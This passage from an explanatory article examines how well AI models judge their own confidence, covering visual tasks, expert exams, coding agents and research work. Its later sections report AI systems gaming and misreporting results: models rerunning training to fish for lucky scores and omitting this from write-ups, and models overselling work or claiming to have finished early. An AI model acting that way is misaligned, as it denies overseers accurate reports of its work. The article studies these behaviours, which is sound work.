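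$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_s^2}$$

Nobody knows the true values for AI models. For illustration, let the general factor have a standard deviation of 6 points and the specific part one of 8. Then

$$\rho = \frac{36}{36 + 64} = 0.36$$

Squaring the correlation of 0.36 gives 0.13, so overconfidence on one task explains about 13% of the variance in the other. If a model is 10 points more overconfident than average on drawings, we would expect it to be 3.6 points more overconfident than average on tax law. Using the drawing results to predict overconfidence on tax law would reduce the typical error only from 10 points to 9.3. If the parts follow normal curves and we compare two models, the one that is more overconfident on drawings would also be more overconfident on tax law 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

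The task effects don't appear in the formula. Suppose three models are overconfident by 19, 25 and 31 points on drawings, and a harder set of drawings adds 20 points to each figure. The average also rises by 20, so each model is as far from it as before and the correlation with tax law stays the same. Models could therefore be very overconfident on both drawings and tax law without any link between the two. The pressure that Kalai and colleagues describe contributes to the general factor only to the extent that it affected some models more than others, and the rest of it belongs to the task effects.

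Averaging a model's overconfidence over five visible tasks would cancel out some of the specific parts and raise the correlation with tax law from 0.36 to 0.52. Adding more tasks could raise it to at most 0.60, because the part specific to tax law would remain unknown. Both figures are correct only if the specific parts of the visible tasks are unrelated, but weak image perception would affect all of those tasks. Suppose that 36 of the 64 units of specific variance in each visible task come from a weakness that all visible tasks share. Any two visible tasks would then have a correlation of 0.72, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of a strong general factor. Each would still have a correlation of only 0.36 with tax law, and averaging over an unlimited number of them would raise it only to 0.42.

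Measurement error makes the observed link even weaker. On a test of 100 questions, a model that is right 70% of the time will typically score about 5 points too high or too low by chance. If both tasks have tests of that length, the expected observed correlation falls from 0.36 to 0.30. The equation also assumes that the general factor has the same weight on every task. If it mattered less for tax law than for drawing, the correlation would be lower.

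### What studies of people have found

Psychologists have looked for a general factor in people's confidence. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, gave 181 young adults in Grenoble four tasks, each with 40 two-choice trials. They recalled word pairs, answered general-knowledge questions, judged which of two circles contained more dots, and sorted and added up short strings of letters and numbers. After each response, they rated their confidence from 0% to 100%.

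People who were more confident on one task tended to be more confident on the others. The correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.39 and averaged 0.31, slightly below the 0.36 in the example above. The highest was between the dots and general knowledge, the pair most like a visible task and a question of fact, but even then confidence on one task explained only 15% of the variance in the other. These figures are for average confidence, not overconfidence. The researchers had planned to measure overconfidence by subtracting accuracy from confidence, but didn't because they had told participants that 0% meant a guess, and a guess between two responses is right half the time.

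Discrimination, measured as metacognitive efficiency, seemed to carry over more strongly. The correlations between tasks ranged from 0.28 to 0.69, again highest between dots and general knowledge. These estimates came from a statistical model that pools information across participants. When the researchers calculated efficiency separately for each person, the correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.25, and only two of the six were statistically significant. They attribute the drop to having just 40 trials per task, and their simulations support this. The 0.69 estimate is still imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.36 to 0.94.

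A larger study found a much stronger link in confidence. *Age-related decreases in global metacognition are independent of local metacognition* (McWilliams, Bibby and colleagues, 2023) tested 304 adults aged 18 to 83 on a memory task and a visual task, adjusting the difficulty so that everyone got about 71% right. Between the two tasks, average confidence had a correlation of 0.81 and metacognitive efficiency had a correlation of 0.60. In the Grenoble study, the confidence correlation for the comparable pair of tasks, word pairs and dots, was 0.19, the lowest of any pair.

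Holding accuracy steady probably accounts for some of the difference, since people in Grenoble who were better at one task had reason to be more confident on it. The two tasks of McWilliams and colleagues were also parts of one game and used the same confidence slider, so a participant who tended to push the slider to the right would have done so on both. A chatbot that states 95% confidence in almost everything would produce a similar correlation. Drawing a picture and answering a tax question have much less in common than two rounds of the same game, so 0.81 is a poor guide to the correlation to expect between them.

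Human correlations of any size also might not hold for AI. Mazancieux and colleagues cite optimism, mood and psychiatric symptoms as influences on a person's confidence across tasks, and it isn't clear that models have anything equivalent. A few companies make most of the leading models, often in families that share data and methods, so thirty models may provide much less independent evidence than thirty people. Companies can also train a model heavily on one skill and not on others, as with the drawing remedy above.

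Other differences could make the link stronger in AI than in people. The same network produces both the drawings and the legal answers, and post-training can change how sure the model sounds about everything. Researchers can also ask a model thousands of questions on each task, so measurement error would hide less of a real correlation than it did with 40 trials per person.

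## Experiments on self-assessment in visual tasks

In the informal tests, models judged their own drawings, and there was no agreed score to compare their verdicts with. Formal experiments usually avoid this problem. Researchers show a model a picture, ask a question with a known answer, and ask the model how sure it is of its answer. These experiments measure how well a model judges its own reading of a picture, which is a different skill from judging its own drawing.

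### Guessing what a sketch shows

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, compared chatbots with people on five tasks, including a game like Pictionary. Five amateur artists sketched the same 25 words, such as "owl", taking 20 seconds over each. The human players were 164 Americans from an online panel. Each saw one artist's sketches and had 15 seconds per sketch to guess what it showed. After five practice sketches with feedback, they predicted how many of the other 20 they would get right. They then guessed those 20 without feedback, gave their confidence in each guess, and estimated how many they had got right. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each played the game 30 times.

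| | Predicted before the game | Got right, out of 20 | Estimated after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 |

Before the game, ChatGPT was about as overconfident as people. Afterwards, people's estimates moved closer to their real scores, while ChatGPT's moved further away. Gemini recognized fewer than one sketch in 20, and none in 11 of its 30 games, but after playing it raised its estimate of its score from 10 to more than 14.

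Oppenheimer's explanation, in the Psychonomic Society podcast interview *The overconfidence of LLMs*, is that people notice how hard each guess felt and adjust their estimates, while chatbots appear to have no such feeling to draw on. Models' greater confidence in their own answers may also have contributed, because the conversation contained 20 of the chatbot's own guesses by the end of the game. Cash and colleagues didn't test this. Not every chatbot got worse, as two Claude models gave more accurate estimates after answering a set of trivia questions than before.

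Gemini's confidence in its individual guesses was more useful than its totals. It tended to be more confident in the guesses that were right, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.79 for people. However, only about 28 of its 600 guesses were right, so the plausible range for its AUROC is 0.62 to 0.85.

The other four tasks were predicting American football games, predicting Oscar winners, and answering two sets of questions that were hard or impossible to look up. One set covered obscure statistics, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024. The other covered an unnamed university, such as whether one sports team had higher grades than another. Every question in these two sets had two possible answers. The table shows the share of answers each group afterwards thought it had got right, followed by the share it actually got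 right.

| | Sketches | Statistics | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% / 62% | 44% / 52% | 56% / 52% |
| ChatGPT (4, then 4o twice) | 80% / 63% | 78% / 63% | 76% / 54% |
| Gemini Flash (1.5 twice, then 2.0) | 72% / 5% | 75% / 45% | 67% / 56% |
| Claude Sonnet (3.5, then 3.7) | not tested | 68% / 73% | 68% / 64% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | not tested | 62% / 60% | 58% / 47% |

The chatbots' estimates varied much less than their accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Flash estimated that it had got about three-quarters of the answers right on both sketches and statistics, but the true figures were 5% and 45%. On football and the Oscars, earlier versions of ChatGPT and Gemini all predicted that they would get between 65% and 68% right. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, one of these earlier versions, looked perfectly calibrated on the Oscars, where it happened to get 68% right.

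Gemini was therefore more overconfident on sketches (67 points) than on statistics (30 points) mainly because it was so bad at recognizing sketches. Someone who saw it fail at the game and expected the same overconfidence on statistics would have overcorrected by 37 points. They would have been right to expect some overconfidence, and more from Gemini than from ChatGPT. On the university questions, though, a newer Gemini was less overconfident than ChatGPT, and two chatbots are too few to show whether rankings carry over between tasks.

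The sketch results date from May and June 2024, and both chatbots have long since been replaced. The game also tested only whether they could recognize other people's drawings, not whether they could draw or judge the quality of their own drawings.

### Photographs, diagrams and positions

In Gemini's case, accuracy explained most of the difference between tasks. But models can be about equally accurate and still differ in confidence. In *Overconfidence is Key*, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) tested GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision in December 2023 on 39 private photographs from Japan, with questions such as how many people were in the picture or where it was taken. GPT-4V got 51% right and Gemini 50%. GPT-4V's stated confidence averaged 63% and Gemini's 88%, so GPT-4V was overconfident by 11 points and Gemini by 38.

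Some of the counting errors were obvious. Shown five octopuses, GPT-4V counted one and Gemini counted two, both with 100% confidence. Shown a flock of more than a hundred birds, GPT-4V declined to count them and gave its confidence as 0%, while Gemini answered 100 with 80% confidence. The figures are rough because there were only 39 pictures and one attempt at each, but a gap of 25 points in average confidence is unlikely to be due to chance.

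A model's internal probabilities can also show high confidence in a wrong count. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the model LLaVA counted four baseball players in a picture of three, assigning the word "four" a probability of 0.92. The part of the model that processes the image had focused on three separate regions, so the error seems to have arisen later, when the model converted the visual information into a number. When the researchers sampled several answers to such questions, the model often switched between "three" and "four", revealing uncertainty that a single answer had not shown.

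Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* They asked ten vision-language models, which take both images and text, to state their confidence on five benchmarks covering college subjects, instructional videos, visual facts and mathematics with diagrams. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and most had an ECE above 0.25 on most benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 did much better, with an ECE of 0.05 on the college questions and between 0.05 and 0.24 on the rest.

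Higher accuracy doesn't explain o3's advantage. On the MathVista problems, o3 and Qwen2.5-VL 72B both got 50% right, but o3's ECE was 0.24 and Qwen's was 0.47. Xuan and colleagues credit o3's ability to work with images during its reasoning, which o4-mini shares. But OpenAI trained both models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of this ability from the effects of other changes in their training.

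The results also show that a model can rank consistently well on calibration while the size of its error varies widely. The video benchmark has three parts, which makes seven scores per model, and o3 and o4-mini took the top two places on all seven. Yet o4-mini's ECE ranged from 0.07 on visual facts to 0.39 on MathVista. From its result on one visual test, a user could have predicted that it would be better calibrated than most of its rivals on the others, but not how large its calibration error would be.

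Xuan and colleagues then gave the models the same problems as pictures and as text, such as a chess game shown as an image of the board or as a list of moves. All ten models except o3 were worse calibrated with pictures. For Qwen2.5-VL 72B on mathematics, the ECE was 0.35 with pictures and 0.008 with text. The text versions of the mathematics problems were easy for the models, so high confidence was usually justified. A user who had seen only the picture results would have been far too suspicious of Qwen2.5-VL's answers to the same problems in text.

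The models still ranked in much the same order with pictures as with text. Across all the problems, the two sets of published ECEs have a rank correlation of 0.83. This is some of the best evidence from visual research that a test with pictures can help to rank models on work in text. However, it comes from only ten models, and both versions contained the same problems, so a model that was bad at chess would do badly on both. Drawing a bicycle and answering a tax question don't overlap in this way. Part of the correlation may also come from differences in the models' accuracy.

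If a model's confidence is unreliable, checking its answer against the picture may be a better way to judge whether it is right. Imran and Lee (2026), in *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning*, tested this on statements such as "the dog is left of the person", using two old models, BLIP-2 and CLIP, which got only 54% and 49% of them right. A separate program located the two objects and compared the positions of their centers. Imran and Lee then trained a classifier to predict whether the model was right, using four signals: whether the positions supported its answer, how much the objects overlapped, how clearly the program had detected them, and the model's internal confidence.

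On 312 test images, the classifier's AUROC for BLIP-2 was 0.67. A method that relied on the model's stated confidence and its consistency across five wordings scored 0.50, no better than chance. Removing the model's internal confidence from the classifier lowered its score only from 0.674 to 0.668. However, the outside check of positions scored 0.49 alone, and it helped only in combination with the other signals, after training on examples with known answers. A person looking at the picture would usually do better than either method, but a layperson has no comparable way to check a tax answer.

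### Swapping and hiding a model's reasoning

Imran and Lee looked for evidence outside the model. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* whether a model's stated confidence depends on the work it has just done. A person rating an answer would normally look back at the steps that led to it, and if the steps were bad, confidence should fall.

The main experiments used Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, and a version of it trained with the calibration method from *VL-Calibration* (2026), which teaches a model to rate its perception and its reasoning separately. Each model received a mathematics problem with a picture, described what it saw, reasoned towards an answer, gave the answer, and stated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers replaced one of these parts with a different version, kept the rest unchanged, and recorded how the probabilities of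 the eleven possible confidence scores changed.

They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). If *P* and *Q* are the two sets of probabilities and *H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, then

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

The JSD is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no scores in common. Yang and colleagues treated anything up to 0.1 as little or no change. For example, if a model is equally likely to give 8 or 9 before a swap and has an 84% chance of giving 9 afterward, the JSD is just under 0.1 and the average score rises from 8.5 to about 8.8. The table shows how often the change was this small.

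| Part replaced | Original model | After calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the picture | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

An unchanged score isn't always a mistake, because two different descriptions of a picture can be equally good and deserve the same confidence. The figures for answers are more troubling, because two different answers to a mathematics problem can't both be right. A model that checked its answer should often change its confidence when the answer changes. The original model usually didn't, and calibration training made such changes even rarer.

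The researchers tested how a single clear error affects a model's confidence. A larger model wrote a correct description, correct reasoning and the right answer. To create the flawed versions, they had a smaller model change one detail of the description, such as a number or a color, or insert one mistake into the reasoning, and they used simple rules to make the answer wrong. Across ten benchmarks, the original 4B model was on average only 6 percentage points more confident in the correct version, and a larger 8B model only 8 points. After calibration training, the differences were 5 and 6.5 points. Confidence changed least when the error was in the description of the picture.

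In another experiment, the model solved the problem as usual, but the researchers hid 25%, 50%, 75% or all of its written work from it when it stated its confidence. Confidence fell slightly as they hid more, but rose again when they hid everything. The original 4B model's average confidence was 4 points higher with its work visible than with all of it hidden. The calibrated version's was 1 point lower with its work visible.

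The researchers also looked for signs of doubt in the models' reasoning, such as "wait" or "let me recheck". These appeared in 22.5% of the original model's solutions and 57% of the calibrated model's. The researchers cut the reasoning off just before each such phrase and again at the end of the sentence containing it, kept the final answer the same, and asked for a confidence rating both times. The original model's confidence moved by no more than 2 points in 78.5% of cases, and the calibrated model's in 49%. Neither model tended to become less confident. In one example, the original model broke off its reasoning with such phrases six times, got the answer wrong and still rated its confidence 9 out of 10. If the models' confidence reflected these doubts, it should have fallen more often than it rose, though not every time, because a "wait" can come before a useful correction.

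The calibrated model nevertheless did well on the usual measures. Training cut the 4B model's ECE from 0.43 to 0.12 and raised its AUROC from 0.54 to 0.76. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can achieve this by learning how often it succeeds on problems of a given difficulty and stating that figure without examining its solution. Suppose a model gets 90% of bar charts right and 50% of geometry problems. If it states those figures as its confidence on every problem of each type, its ECE will be zero and its confidence will partly separate right answers from wrong ones, but it will give the same confidence to right and wrong geometry answers.

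Calibration of this kind would carry over to tax law only if the model had also learned how often it gets tax questions right. But the habit of not checking could affect every subject. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which changing the answer to a text question left models' confidence almost unchanged. If a model ignores its work on both pictures and text, some of its hidden failures may have the same cause as its visible ones.

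It isn't clear how far this applies to leading chatbots. The models in these experiments had 4 or 8 billion parameters, and the only one outside the Qwen3-VL family also used a Qwen language model. Most of the problems were mathematical. A much larger model that reasons at length may attend more to its own work, which is consistent with o3's results.

### How well recent models count and draw

Models in 2026 count much better than GPT-4V did, but their accuracy depends heavily on the picture. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) tested exact counting on arrays of dots, everyday photographs and photographs crowded with similar objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro got at least 96% of the dot arrays right in every setting tested. Claude Sonnet 5 got 58% to 80% of the dot arrays right, depending on the setting, and 74% to 82% of the everyday photographs, but at most 25% of the crowded ones.

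*Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) tested how accurately models count objects in photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash was off by an average of 4.4 objects, Claude Opus 4.7 by 6.7, GPT-5.4 by 8.6, and a program built specially for counting by 16.7. Claude did better than Gemini on a measure that gives extra weight to large errors, which suggests that Gemini occasionally missed by a very wide margin. *HoloCount* (2026) finds that models are still influenced by what language leads them to expect instead of counting what is in the picture.

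Counting is harder in video. The best of 16 models in *CountVideoBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the exact number for only 27.6% of the videos. *CountVideoBench* also measured how often models declined to answer, a simple form of self-assessment. Eight of the 16 gave a count for at least 97% of the videos, although none was exactly right on much more than a quarter. The others declined more often, up to half the time in one case. A rough count can be useful, and most models scored at least 13 points higher when the researchers accepted answers within 10% of the true number. But a user who saw only the number would have no warning that it was probably wrong.

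Newer versions of most of these models have since appeared, so the best available at the end of 2026 may count better. Comparable figures for drawing are scarce. Willison's recent pelicans had sound bicycle frames, but the spoiled copies of the *Mona Lisa* and the mislabeled map of Africa date from the same summer. *SVGEval* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included graphics from existing collections in its test alongside drawings by various models, because the models rarely reached the same quality. It describes misplaced objects and broken shapes as especially common faults in the models' drawings.

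### Judging drawings

*SVGEval* mainly tested whether models can tell good drawings from bad ones. People rated 500 drawings from 1 to 5 on match to the request, attractiveness, layout and soundness of shapes, and experts settled disagreements. Twelve general-purpose models then rated the same drawings and were given the request, the code and the finished picture. Gemini 3 Pro came closest to the human scores, with an average error of 0.71 points. GPT-5.2 was off by 0.95, and the worst model by 1.36.

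The models did better on another 500 examples with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture was free of stray marks, with accuracy ranging from 69% to 89%. In the ratings, they made larger errors on layout and shape than on attractiveness or on whether the drawing matched the request. Faults in layout and shape make a bicycle look wrong, so a model might recognize a drawing as a bicycle without noticing that a wheel is detached.

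Wang, Chen and colleagues also trained a model specifically to rate drawings, which reduced the average error to 0.58. When they trained and tested it without the code, the error rose only to 0.62, but without the picture it rose to 0.96. The code alone is a poor basis for judging a drawing, which helps explain why ChatGPT described its pictures falsely in Shane's tests.

Training can make a model's ratings correlate closely with those of professionals. *IntroSVG* (2026) presents a model that draws, examines the finished picture and criticizes it. Five professional designers rated drawings for 100 requests without knowing which method had produced them, and the model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.94. However, the correlation would be just as high if the model had scored every drawing two points higher than the designers did.

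No published study seems to have measured how well current models judge their own rendered drawings. The *SVGEval* results don't show whether the models rated drawings too high or too low, or whether they favored their own. The *IntroSVG* ratings mixed drawings from several methods. In the experiments on text, models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own, which gives some reason to expect a similar bias with drawings. A model could therefore rate other models' drawings accurately and still overrate its own.

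## Self-assessment in expert work: graded tests and field reports

Anyone could have checked the answers in most of the visual experiments by looking at the pictures, but judging work in law, medicine or research takes the right training. Specialists can write questions and fix the answers in advance, which allows large tests but leaves out most of what people ask professionals to do. Programmers can write software tests that are hidden from the model, which can check long pieces of work but only on the points the programmers thought of. Experts can also review finished work, which covers everything they care about but takes so long that they seldom review more than a few pieces.

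### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test with fixed answers is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, written by nearly 1,000 specialists. Its organizers wanted something harder because, as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains, models were already scoring above 90% on older tests such as MMLU. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page gives each model's accuracy and, for most models, a calibration error based on the confidence the model stated with each answer:

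$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

This resembles ECE, but it squares the gaps before averaging them, so large gaps count for more. A model's average overconfidence can't exceed this figure. The table gives it in percentage points.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| First on the leaderboard | 54.8% | 39 |
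| Second on the leaderboard | 46.5% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a calibration error of 51, close to the 54 it would have had if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer. The second-place model was just as accurate but had a calibration error of only 20. Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the newest models on the list, has an accuracy of 46.1% but no published calibration error.

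When the test first appeared, the models had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80. The errors have fallen since then, probably because models answer more questions correctly rather than because they state lower confidence. Across the 53 models with both figures, calibration error falls by about one point for each extra point of accuracy, with a correlation of −0.83. We would see this pattern if all the models stated similar confidence and the better ones got more answers right. A few models, including the one in second place, have much lower errors than their accuracy would predict, so they probably state lower confidence.

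These figures almost certainly exaggerate how overconfident models are on ordinary expert questions, such as a tenant's about a deposit, because the organizers accepted a question only if several leading models had failed it. If a perfectly calibrated model answered 100 questions with 90% confidence and got 90 right, it would score zero on a test made from the other ten and appear overconfident by 90 points. The organizers filtered with older models, so the effect is weaker for new ones, but language models are still unusually likely to get these questions wrong.

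Errors in the answer key also make models look more overconfident than they are. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert audit of 202 physics questions from the exam. It attributes 86 of the 98 rejections to faults in the questions or their official answers, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. Without the 86 faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average accuracy rose from 47% to 79%. If its stated confidence had averaged 85% on both sets, its overconfidence would have fallen from 38 points to 6. An audit of rejections can't find cases where a wrong official answer matched the model's, so 79% may be slightly too high. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a lower rate of faults. Its researchers closely reviewed 99 questions and found that 16 had wrong or unphysical official answers. Either rate is high enough to distort a calibration figure. The organizers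 have been correcting the questions in a separate version of the exam, most recently in September 2026.

*SciPredict* (2026) tested a different kind of expert question by having models predict the outcomes of real experiments in the natural sciences and rate their confidence. The models' ratings barely distinguished right predictions from wrong ones. Human experts rated how feasible each outcome was to predict, and the models were more accurate on the outcomes the experts considered feasible to predict. The experts' ratings were therefore a better guide to when a model would be right than the model's own confidence.

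### Coding agents and hidden tests

Short questions can't show whether a model notices that a long job has gone wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, which read files, edit them and run commands to produce a solution. Three agents attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. Hidden tests checked whether each solution worked.

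For each task, a separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, this copy could see only the task and the existing code. Afterwards, it could also see the finished solution, but it couldn't run tests. In a final version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
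| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After the work, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Of the estimates for failed tasks, 62% put the chance of success at 70% or higher. The opposite mistake was much rarer, as 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. The reviewing copy received the solution as another agent's work, so the extra confidence that models place in answers from their own side of a conversation can't explain these results.

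The estimates were also poor at separating good solutions from bad ones. After an ordinary review, the AUROC was 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude. All three did slightly better before the work, when they had less information, though the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of correctly adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, because the work depended on an exact name that it couldn't look up. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy solution, but the solution failed.

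Asking for a critical review lowered the share of failed solutions that received an estimate of 70% or higher from 72% to 45%. It also lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one example, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line fix for a library catalogue, which failed. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

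However, a lower estimate isn't necessarily better informed. Asking GPT to find bugs lowered its estimates by 11 points on working solutions and 12 on failures, so subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would have had nearly the same effect. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on working solutions and 18 on failures, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16, which suggests that those two models found some real faults. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance.

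A similar pattern appeared while the agents were still working. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success had dropped to 17%, below its true success rate, but it had dropped about as much on tasks that later succeeded as on those that failed. Asking other models didn't help much either. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and that shared prediction was right only 13% of the time.

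A solution can pass the hidden tests and still fail in a situation that nobody tested, and a reasonable solution can fail them because they require something to be done in a particular way. A reviewer that judged a solution sound might therefore occasionally have been right even though the solution failed the tests. This is unlikely to account for gaps of 34 to 55 points after the ordinary review.

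### Forecasts on open mathematical problems

In mathematics, a computer can check a finished proof line by line, so the verdict is much less open to dispute. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026) used this to test GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on research-level work. In August 2026, the researchers asked the model to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it believed it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. The model then spent about three weeks attempting them.

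The researchers excluded conjectures that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's stated chance of success on these averaged 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

| Stated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
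| 90% | 1 | 0 |

The model was overconfident at every level, but its ranking of the problems was useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. The 17 problems with a stated chance of 75% or more included four of the nine it solved, so a mathematician with time for only a few problems would have done well to start with those 17. The ranking's usefulness is uncertain, though, because there were only nine successes and some of them relied on the same argument.

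The way the model chose the problems probably added to its overconfidence. Even if its guesses about thousands of conjectures were too high as often as too low, its list would still include many that it had overrated, because overrating a conjecture made it more likely to reach the 50% threshold. The same effect would occur if someone asked a chatbot which of their legal problems it can handle.

The model's reports after the work were quite different from these forecasts. For 75 of the conjectures, the final records listed only partial progress. Separate copies of the model had to approve any claimed solution, so the records don't show how many false claims the first copy made. But the process as a whole identified its failures, even though the forecasts had been far too optimistic.

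### Research papers graded by specialists

Most research has no hidden test or formal proof to show whether it succeeded. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and had one or more of each paper's human authors grade the result. For each paper, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and rented processors for its experiments.

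The human authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. One agent had tested a few signals that failed and concluded that no such signal could work, which the human reviewer called "a huge leap". As instructed, the agents also had copies of themselves review their drafts. Over many rounds of revision, the copies never recommended acceptance, but they mostly gave a "Weak Reject", a milder verdict than the humans gave.

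The self-reviews even found many of the same faults. In its final self-review of the paper that made the huge leap, the agent objected that a negative result from six hand-designed statistics didn't establish the general claim. The agents responded to this criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again, and they gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had been less critical of early drafts. Better self-assessment might have prompted a change of direction, but much of the problem was how the agents responded to the criticism they already had.

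Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make the papers look better. The agents began with attractive claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. In five cases, a helper given work by an agent invented or misdescribed a result, but the agents had been told to double-check and caught all five. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra ended similarly, with an unimpressive negative result honestly reported.

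Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the self-reviews would have been accurate for a good one. Always answering "Weak Reject" would have worked just as well. The human graders knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Expert verdicts also vary. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in which separate committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of the papers.

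Some expert reviews cover more ordinary work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on tasks that staff do at Epoch AI, a research organization, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including newer versions of those two, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A layperson can judge some aspects of a design by eye but not the quality of a research plan. If evaluators also had the models grade their own work on tasks like these, they could compare self-assessment on visible and expert-only work, using the same graders for both.

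### Results that the models knew were inflated

The agents in the Kirgis study overrated their work but reported it fairly. Another experiment at Epoch AI found almost the reverse. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training a language model. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for speed, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable achieved no real improvement.

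Both models reported more than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, so that a lucky run would make a useless method look better. In the transcripts, both recognized that this would falsely raise their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also presented the methods as new and barely acknowledged the earlier work that the models had drawn on in their reasoning.

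A calibration test could miss this problem entirely. If someone had asked Fable privately whether its method worked, it might have given an accurate answer. It helps to divide an overstatement into two parts. Let *R* be the chance of success that a model reports, *J* the chance it would give if asked for a frank assessment, and *T* the share of such work that actually succeeds:

$$R - T = (R - J) + (J - T)$$

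The first part is misreporting and the second is misjudgment. Suppose a model reports that its result is 90% likely to hold up but would say 60% if it answered frankly, and only 40% of such results do hold up. Of the 50 points of overstatement, 30 are misreporting and 20 are misjudgment. The coding reviewers, which were fresh copies with no work of their own to defend, appear mostly to have misjudged. In the Epoch experiment, the models' own reasoning suggests misreporting, although Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of the behavior was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence.

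*J* is hard to measure because the way a question is asked can change the model's answer. When Gary Smith suggested faults in a mislabeled picture, GPT-5 agreed with him even when the faults weren't there. A model's admission that its work is unfinished is therefore weak evidence unless it answers differently when asked the same question about finished work.

The two experiments also used different incentives. Epoch's models had a numerical score to beat, and a lucky rerun could raise their own score. The agents in the Kirgis study were trying to satisfy critical reviewers, and a more attractive claim could have led to another rejection. This may explain why one study found inflated results and the other didn't, but the models and instructions also differed.

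### Greenblatt's field report

Misreporting may be more common in daily use than in formal tests. In April 2026, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that, in his experience, models often oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. He saw this mostly on tasks that were large, difficult or hard to check with a program, and much less on routine software work.

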